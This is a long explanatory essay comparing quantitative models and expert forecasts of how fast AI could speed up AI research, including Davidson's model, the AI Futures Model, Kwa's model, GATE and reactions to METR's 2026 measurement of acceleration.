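| All cognitive tasks, if AGI needs about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The second row is slower because Davidson expected AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it can do more than 20% of AI research, and progress is already faster.

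His report also points out that if the compute needed for AGI is fixed, a faster final step means AGI arrives later. A short step leaves little time for partly capable systems to help with research, so progress before it continues at the old pace.

The size of the gap is the model's weakest input. One argument for a small gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which would correspond to roughly ten times as much training compute. An argument for a large gap is that machines have long been much better at some tasks than at others, so AI could do the easiest 20% of tasks decades before the hardest. Davidson's figure of 10,000 is a judgement he reached by weighing such arguments.

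### What happened when users updated the inputs

With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted AGI around 2040. A user who updated it in 2025 kept the feedback and changed two inputs. The interactive version had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's newer data implied about 12-fold. Using the newer rate alone moved full automation of the economy to late 2034. The user also changed the starting point, guessing that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

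The user's overall estimate was 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035. Little data supports the 2.5% guess, so the new date isn't much more reliable than the old one, but the exercise shows where the original forecast went wrong. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that Davidson, like Cotra, had wrongly assumed that algorithms improve by only 30% a year. Cotra had taken her figure mainly from a single paper on image recognition. At that rate, efficiency grows 3.7-fold in five years rather than 240-fold. A model with a feedback loop still needs an accurate estimate of ordinary progress, because an error in that estimate can outweigh the loop's effect.

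### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

For the period after AI can do all the coding, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), from the *AI 2027* team, first estimates how long human researchers would need for each further step with a fixed stock of chips. It then divides that time by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster software improves with AI's help than without it.

| Step | Time for people alone (median) | Multiplier, from start to end of step | Forecast date of completion |
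|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 to 25 | July 2027 |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | November 2027 |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | April 2028 |

Four years of work takes ten months at five times the normal pace and two months at 25 times. The pace rises during the step, and the simulated median time was just under four months. The dates assume the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

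Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined coding becoming about 100 times as fast, but they set the first multiplier at only five because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The later multipliers depend on much weaker evidence, including surveys of AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

The medians are very uncertain. The 80% interval for how long people working alone would take to complete the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast also assumed returns to research, r, between about 1.6 and 2.8, which makes each doubling of AI's speed-up take 22% to 36% less time than the one before. A reader who thinks r is below 1 would reject this acceleration regardless of the dates.

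### How the AI Futures Model works

In December 2025, the same group published the AI Futures Model, which covers the years before and after full coding automation in one simulation. Its outside inputs are projections of a leading company's compute and human staff. The feedback enters through coding and *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. More coding labour lets the company run more experiments, although extra coders have diminishing returns and the supply of chips for experiments limits the gain. Research taste then determines how much the company learns from each experiment:

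research effort = experiments run × research taste

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort × S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better software adds to effective compute, which improves both coding and taste, and the loop repeats.

The model scores research taste on a scale where the median researcher at an AI company gets 1 and the best in a thousand gets 3.7. AI's taste rises steadily with effective compute, but this makes little difference at first because AI replaces only the worst human judgement. Once AI's taste surpasses that of the best researchers, every further improvement benefits the whole company.

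The team marks the stages with milestones. An *automated coder* can replace a company's entire coding staff. A *superhuman AI researcher* also matches the best human researchers' taste, so the company no longer needs human researchers. *AI 2027* also required its superhuman versions to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the people they replaced, so dates for its milestones can't be compared directly with dates for these.

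After full coding automation, chips for experiments become the main limit, and further gains from coding matter less and less. Progress can then speed up on a fixed stock of chips only if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, each doubling of AI's speed-up takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the last. Eli Lifland's median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling takes about 20% *longer*. This is the same test as whether r exceeds 1, with m/β, here about 0.8, in the place of r. Lifland's values are uncertain enough that the doublings speed up in 38% of his simulations.

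With Lifland's settings, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. It gave a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. In many simulations, growth in compute sustains progress even when improvements in research taste alone wouldn't. A member of the team checked this by delaying the automated coder to about 2040. The step to superintelligence took about four years, compared with 2.7 with an earlier start, apparently because compute grows more slowly later on. Lifland moved his own median for the automated coder to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

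### How far the feedback moves the date

The team doesn't appear to have published a run of the December model with only AI's help switched off. The closest substitute is the team's comparison of that model with the older *AI 2027* model. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. The team attributed about two of those years to a weaker effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. New parameter estimates, slower growth of compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about one year.

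The older model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research effort, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The correction, which was sound in principle, was to use a β above zero, so that the gain fades as ideas get harder to find. The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI would help in the years before full automation. About half of that reduction came from fixing a bug in the older model, and the rest came from choosing a less optimistic way to interpolate between the present and full automation, which was a matter of judgement.

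The shape of the time-horizon curve moved the date further than that. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was 2029 if time horizons grew superexponentially and 2034 if they grew exponentially. Because people disagree strongly about this curve, the team looked for other ways to estimate the date. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, added estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

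The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move the date to November 2027. If uplift were only 1.04, the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, a five-month doubling time would move it to 2030.

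Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three, and the team acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favored values that fit its existing views. The August version accounted for the time a company needs to retrain a model with new methods, which made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

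### Kwa's model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was hard to understand and far too sensitive to the time-horizon curve. Changing that one setting could move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons:

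growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so the formula includes the 1/(1 − f) speed-up from partial automation. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute. As effective compute grows, f follows an S-shaped curve, approaching but never reaching 100%.

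Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032, and in most runs research output in 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. He left out superexponential growth, full automation and any improvement in research taste beyond the human level, all of which would make progress faster. However, his formula lets labour and compute replace each other somewhat more easily than the AI Futures Model does, which makes the forecast progress faster.

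In Kwa's equations, with every parameter at the middle of his range, AI becomes able to do 99% of the tasks in early 2033. If AI's help stays frozen at its January 2026 level, this happens only about nine months later. The feedback makes little difference because labour has a low exponent. Even at 99% automation, where each researcher gets through 100 times as much work, research is only about 2.6 times as fast as it would be with no AI. Growth in compute and the progress already under way account for most of the advance. A higher exponent for labour would widen the gap, and Kwa's range for it allows a speed-up of up to fivefold at 99% automation.

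Kwa's dates depend most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. At the middle of his range, raising f from 50% to 73% takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Kwa found that 99% automation comes after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns also diminish strongly, if progress stalls, or if governments or companies deliberately slow it down.

That claim is too strong for a model that Kwa built in about 15 hours from "educated guesses" and couldn't test on older data, because AI did so little research before 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* called the model implausibly confident about reaching 99% before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view is more uncertain.

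### The loop through the wider economy

In Epoch AI's GATE model, AI-driven economic growth pays for more AI, a feedback loop missing from both Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model. Like Davidson's model, GATE estimates the compute needed for AGI and divides software and hardware research into tasks that AI gradually takes over. It also models AI's effects on the rest of the economy. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034.

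| Model | AI speeds up software research | AI speeds up chip research | Economic growth or investment responds to AI | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly through rising research and training budgets | Median of 3 years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks; AGI around 2040 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Yes, through coding and research taste | No | No | Automated coder in late 2030 with Lifland's settings |
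| Kwa (February 2026) | Yes, through a single share of tasks | No | No | 99% of AI research tasks in 2032 |
| GATE | Yes | Yes | Yes | AGI in 2034 |

The models with the most feedback loops don't give the earliest dates. Davidson and GATE start from estimates of how much compute AGI needs, while the other two start from what AI can do now, and this difference affects the dates more than the number of loops does. The models also forecast different milestones, and an automated coder requires much less capability than AGI. Lifland thinks that adding chip research and economic growth to the AI Futures Model would mostly speed up progress after coding is automated, because those loops take longer to have an effect.

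### The test of November 2026

METR's November report provided figures for a quantity that the AI Futures Model had already forecast. METR's central figures were a doubled pace, with about 80% of the increase due to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used them to calculate an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7. In the group's August forecasts, even the most aggressive distribution, Kokotajlo's, had put the probability of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%.

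In August, the team had used a range of measures to estimate that the world was moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The new reading covered only AI's effect on research, which was five months ahead of the scenario. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

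They published within five days of METR's report and warned that their modelling might contain errors. To check the new forecast, they used several simple extrapolations alongside the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertainty |
| Extend Anthropic's own ratings of how far it has automated its research | Late 2027 |
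| Extend the rising gain in research speed per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year earlier |
| Extend staff's own reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the August model and its parameter ranges but discards every simulated history that doesn't match METR's estimate. The surviving runs give an earlier date than the straight line because they include the further speed-up from automation and usually start with better research taste. In the median surviving run, AI's taste in September 2026 already matched that of a median human researcher.

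Adding a second condition, that the acceleration had been 1.2 in May 2026, moved the forecast later. Most runs that reached 1.7 in November had grown faster than this condition allows. A lower figure for May makes the loop look stronger, because AI's help must have grown faster to reach the same level by November. If the acceleration went from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, the part above 1 doubled every 3.3 months. If it had started at 1.1, that part would have doubled every 2.1 months. If those rates continued, AI would be making progress five times as fast after another eight months in the first case, but after little more than five months in the second.

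The filtered forecast depends on both the size of the acceleration and its recent growth, and the evidence is even weaker for the growth than for the size. The February median should carry less weight than the simpler estimates because it comes from a small, unusual fraction of the simulations and leaves out the evidence about May.

### Why the model missed the speed-up

A forecaster who builds a feedback loop into a model must still decide how strong to make it. The December 2025 revision weakened the loop in the years before full automation, for reasons that seemed good at the time. If METR is right, the team overcorrected or left out some way AI helps. Lifland and colleagues tried several explanations, including different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

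Filtering keeps any run that matches the new number, so it can't show which explanation is right. The remaining runs produce the speed-up partly through the AI's good research taste. METR found that staff at Anthropic still used AI mainly as an assistant, although the August update reports preliminary tests in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on problems with checkable answers. If the actual speed-up had another cause, such as unusually useful help with coding, the filtered model fits November's figure for the wrong reason and could be badly wrong about 2027.

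People who relied on their own judgement also missed the acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz finds their surprise harder to explain than the result, since Anthropic had already reported in September a pace at least 1.5 times as fast. The August model came too early to use that figure, but by November some of the surprise seems to have come from people discounting what the companies said about themselves.

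The measurement may also be too high. The 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the increase, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. If AI caused only half of the increase, the acceleration would be 1.33, much closer to what forecasters expected. Ajeya Cotra, who has warned that the feedback loop could produce extremely dangerous AI, agrees that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

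An uncertain measurement also should not completely replace an earlier forecast. Suppose the old model's central guess for November was 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. METR's range for the overall pace, with AI causing 80% of the increase, implies an acceleration between about 1.2 and 2.1. If we treat that range as an 80% interval and both estimates as bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the combined best guess is about 1.4. Someone who thinks the old model deserved little trust should end up closer to 1.7. But if they filter the model on 1.7 and still trust its account of what happens next, they are rejecting its prediction while relying on its structure.

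Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but not its full size. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a great deal.

The strongest contrary data are OpenAI's records of the research tasks that AI completes inside the company, which Naam uses in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the length of these tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart implied. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable records, so his finding doesn't contradict METR's. AI could be speeding up research at Anthropic by helping people with many short tasks while remaining unable to do long ones alone. The feedback loop would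 then already be stronger than the August model predicted, but a superhuman AI researcher could still arrive later than the November forecasts predicted.

Little of the change in dates depends on future feedback. The straight-line extrapolation of research taste assumes no further acceleration and still gives a date in the second half of 2027, because recent progress was so fast. The filtered model's date is only five to seven months earlier, partly because it starts from a higher point. For a milestone this near, whether the recent pace is real and lasts matters more than how the model represents the feedback loop. Feedback would make a much larger difference after the milestone, but Lifland and colleagues have no comparable data to test it there.

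## What forecasters and expert panels assume

Most people who forecast AI progress give a date or a probability without building a simulation, so the research feedback loop affects their forecasts only through their judgement. A forecast of human-level AI in 2035 doesn't show whether the forecaster expects steady progress until then or slow progress followed by an explosion.

### A pilot study that asked about feedback directly

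METR (2025) asked the question directly in a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events. Eight participants had experience with AI research or AI forecasting, though METR cautions that they don't represent AI experts in general. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in general forecasting contests.

Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024, which would make progress at least three times as fast. METR imagined a panel of experts comparing models by their economic value, in order to count gains that text-prediction scores miss, such as better reasoning.

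Tripling the pace of progress is a demanding threshold. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, with fivefold growth in training compute and a threefold gain from algorithms. Three times that pace would be 15³, or about 3,400-fold a year. If training compute still grew only fivefold, algorithms would have to improve about 675-fold a year, which is about six times their old pace.

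| Assumption | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| An expert panel agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some much more sceptical |

The experts and superforecasters both thought that beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would reveal little, because many expected it to happen by 2027 anyway. One participant suspected that developers would train models specifically for the benchmark, and another thought the benchmark left out novelty and open-ended planning. METR concludes that seeing AI succeed at month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. But the experts' median barely moved, so the convergence came almost entirely from the superforecasters. The groups had only eight and ten people, so a few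 different answers could shift their medians.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would follow from an acceleration. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling in a year, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the groups assumed a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied AGI. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

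Anthropic's recent progress doesn't settle whether the threefold speed-up is coming. Its capability index now rises by about 29 points a year, roughly 3.7 times the industry's pace before April 2024, which is more than threefold. But if a doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, 29 points amount to only 6.4 doublings a year, and the speed-up in the pilot's question requires nearly 12. The two results conflict because an index point doesn't represent the same multiple of effective compute in both periods. The faster pace would also have to last two years.

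### Panels that give dates

Larger panels mostly forecast when AI will reach some level of ability. FRI regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI venues, and its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Anyone can enter a prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus.

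| Panel | How feedback enters | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Asked directly, but separately from the dates | More than half gave the argument for an intelligence explosion at least about an even chance; 50% chance by 2047 that machines beat people at every task |
| FRI's LEAP, April–May 2026 | Only implied in a date | AGI in 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it arrives before 2100 |
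| Metaculus, July 2026 | Only implied in a date | "Weakly general" AI in August 2028; first general AI system in October 2032 |

The LEAP figures, from FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), use a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus's harder milestone includes a physical task, assembling a model car, so the four years between the dates for its two milestones don't measure how fast forecasters expect AI research to accelerate.

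AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Most gave this at least about an even chance, but they probably didn't build it into their forecast dates. In the same survey, the forecast date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do every *occupation* was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the respondents can't have derived both dates from one consistent picture of progress.

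### How past forecasts turned out

AI has often progressed faster than panels expected, especially in mathematics and language. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI now says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

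AI Impacts' earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), predicted that AI would write high-school essays in 2026, but chatbots could write passable ones by 2023. It predicted that AI would drive trucks in 2027, which may prove too early. As with Cotra's forecast, these errors don't show that leaving out feedback caused them.

Expertise in AI does not make someone a good forecaster, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges. It cites a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The 2017 survey was more optimistic about experts' forecasts, arguing that experts could draw on the regularity of long-term trends in computing and AI performance. If they do, the date a panel predicts is itself partly a trend extrapolation, so it isn't an independent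 check on other extrapolations.

### Reports that describe a range

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, continue at its current pace, or speed up sharply if AI begins to accelerate AI research. The last path explicitly includes this feedback, but readers who need a date still have to estimate how likely each path is.

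A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. That date doesn't require stronger feedback. A 16-hour horizon in spring 2026, doubling every four months, would reach three working months, or about 500 hours, around the end of 2027. The assumption that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to research is harder to justify.

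*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, describes how automated researchers might speed up progress at a laboratory whose algorithms already become four times as efficient each year. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain could rise to 40-fold in an extreme case, or to eightfold or 4.8-fold in milder ones. Measured in doublings per year, progress would be 2.7, 1.5 or 1.13 times as fast as before.

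The essay calls the 40-fold case unlikely because human researchers may already have found most of the practical gains. But METR's findings could mean that Anthropic's algorithms now improve about three times as fast as before. That would exceed even the extreme case, although AI didn't cause all of the increase.

### Slow adoption and research that resists automation

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption depends on how fast organizations, laws and habits change, and that better models do little to speed up those changes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.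 Early evidence on language models fits this pattern. A large Danish survey covering 11 occupations exposed to AI found effects on earnings and hours of less than 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that automating research tasks speeds up discovery proportionally. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they observe that scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress has not sped up to match. AI could widen this gap by increasing output without increasing understanding. A laboratory could likewise run many more experiments and learn little from most of them.

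The best reply is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy, since it can use a new model for research before releasing it. METR's estimate for Anthropic also counts improvements in finished models rather than papers or lines of code, so useless output wouldn't raise it. Slow adoption can still weaken the feedback loop by limiting revenue, because customers must eventually pay for the chips. In *Paul Christiano*, a November interview, Patel (2026) asked why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

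### How much AI labour is worth

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a different argument for acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of human researchers. The figure compares yearly percentage increases, with AI labour growing 25-fold and the number of researchers growing by 4%. On the logarithmic scale of a trend line, AI labour is growing about 80 times as fast.

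Critics object that the comparison counts better chips and software for AI but leaves out better tools for human researchers. The sources of AI's growth also depend on one another, since investors may stop paying for bigger training runs if algorithms stop improving. New technologies often improve quickly and then slow down, as genome sequencing did. MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence that software progress can sustain itself comes from four narrow fields, including computer vision, with only ten years of records, and game-playing by trial and error, with only four.

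These objections weaken the case for a self-sustaining loop, and one of the essay's authors has put the chance of an explosion from software alone at only about 40%. But the essay's main argument doesn't depend on such a loop. If AI does 1% as much research as people and its labour then grows 25-fold in a year, total research labour rises by about 28%. If AI instead starts out doing as much research as people, the same growth multiplies the total 13-fold. This threshold effect comes from AI's rising share of the work, and it occurs even if AI's own research adds nothing to its growth. Discoveries would speed up less than labour grows, because researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for experiments.

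Some of the critics' evidence is now out of date. In 2025 they could point to new mathematics problems on which the best model scored only 25%. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes GPT-6 as able to solve Millennium Prize problems but unable to edit Patel's videos. That unevenness still supports the critics' doubts that benchmarks can predict general research ability.

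### What sceptics said after METR's report

The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed most of METR's findings, then grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that evidence about automating AI research isn't evidence about the later step to superintelligence. An AI might become the best AI researcher and still lack data from medicine, law or management. METR measured nothing that bears on this later step, so its findings give no reason to change their mind to someone who expected progress to stall there.

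Patel's reply is the best: better learning methods usually spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later worked for images and much else. Developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple coding. Patel therefore expects AI that excels at AI research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. That progress took about six years, so he is predicting a sixfold speed-up, twice the one METR asked about in its pilot.

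Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that an AI can only improve a score that someone has defined well, and that defining it is most of the work. Patel replied that researchers already have general measures that are hard to fake, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also commissioned a comparison of public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the data improved mainly through filtering and generating synthetic text, which AI researchers can do without knowing other fields. This supports his view for basic language ability, but it is weaker evidence about skills that people learn on the job and rarely write down.

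Naam still argues that forecasts based on benchmarks overstate what AI can do, and he now cites Google's records of real work as well as OpenAI's. Ege Erdil, whose argument against extrapolating from present abilities was discussed earlier, is also less convinced than the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion is near. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A forecaster with a late median can therefore still see a substantial chance of an explosion within three years, and readers would miss this if a panel reported only a single date.

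### How individuals revised their forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts show how closely such judgements can follow recent data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), written in August 2025, describes reasonably compelling arguments he had seen for very fast progress that year, perhaps including eight-hour time horizons by August. Horizons were actually doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than before but did not involve a very large jump. For 2026, he expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi, well below the 1.7 that METR's central figures imply. His forecast was reasonable given the 2025 data, but it was too cautious if METR is right.

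Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, changed his view partly for a different reason. He cites AI's performance on mathematics and computer-science research as well as the reports from METR and Anthropic, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Speaking for himself, he told Patel there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. In lectures collected as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects automated AI research to follow the path AI has taken in mathematics.

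The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel as predicting that AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ajeya Cotra went furthest in extending the new trend. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on projecting the change in pace as well as the pace itself, and METR has measured that change only roughly.

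In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) considers it much more likely than before that AI research will be fully automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. Others tend to combine these two conclusions. He thinks better models add much more research labour than he had assumed, but his view has changed less on whether that labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. He argues that METR's findings are evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already prevents any large speed-up, but that the shortage could still take effect later.

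Even that modest update may be too large. Davidson attributes the roughly doubled pace to more labour, but Tadepalli thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of it. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's progress is weaker evidence of how well researchers can do without extra chips. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the increase, but most of the evidence for this is secret.

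Mowshowitz worries that some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Most of these forecasters are reacting to the same report, and Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for help or comments on her essay, so their agreement adds much less evidence than several independent forecasts would. Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

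### Why forecasts assume that nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Christiano puts a similar condition on his one-in-three chance. The condition separates the question about technology from the one about politics. An expert in AI research may have no special insight into what governments or company boards will do.

An overall probability also has to account for politics. If there is a 40% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule out superintelligence for a year, Christiano's one in three becomes 0.6 × 1/3, or 20%. A slowdown is plausible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on superintelligence.

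Comparing such a forecast directly with a Metaculus date is misleading, because Metaculus forecasters predict what will actually happen, including any pause. LEAP's median dates are instead conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

The forecasts can also affect the outcome. Christiano wants laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can secure their models against theft, and his forecast is part of his case for the pause. If they follow his advice and superintelligence doesn't arrive within the year, that alone won't show whether his one-in-three estimate was too high.
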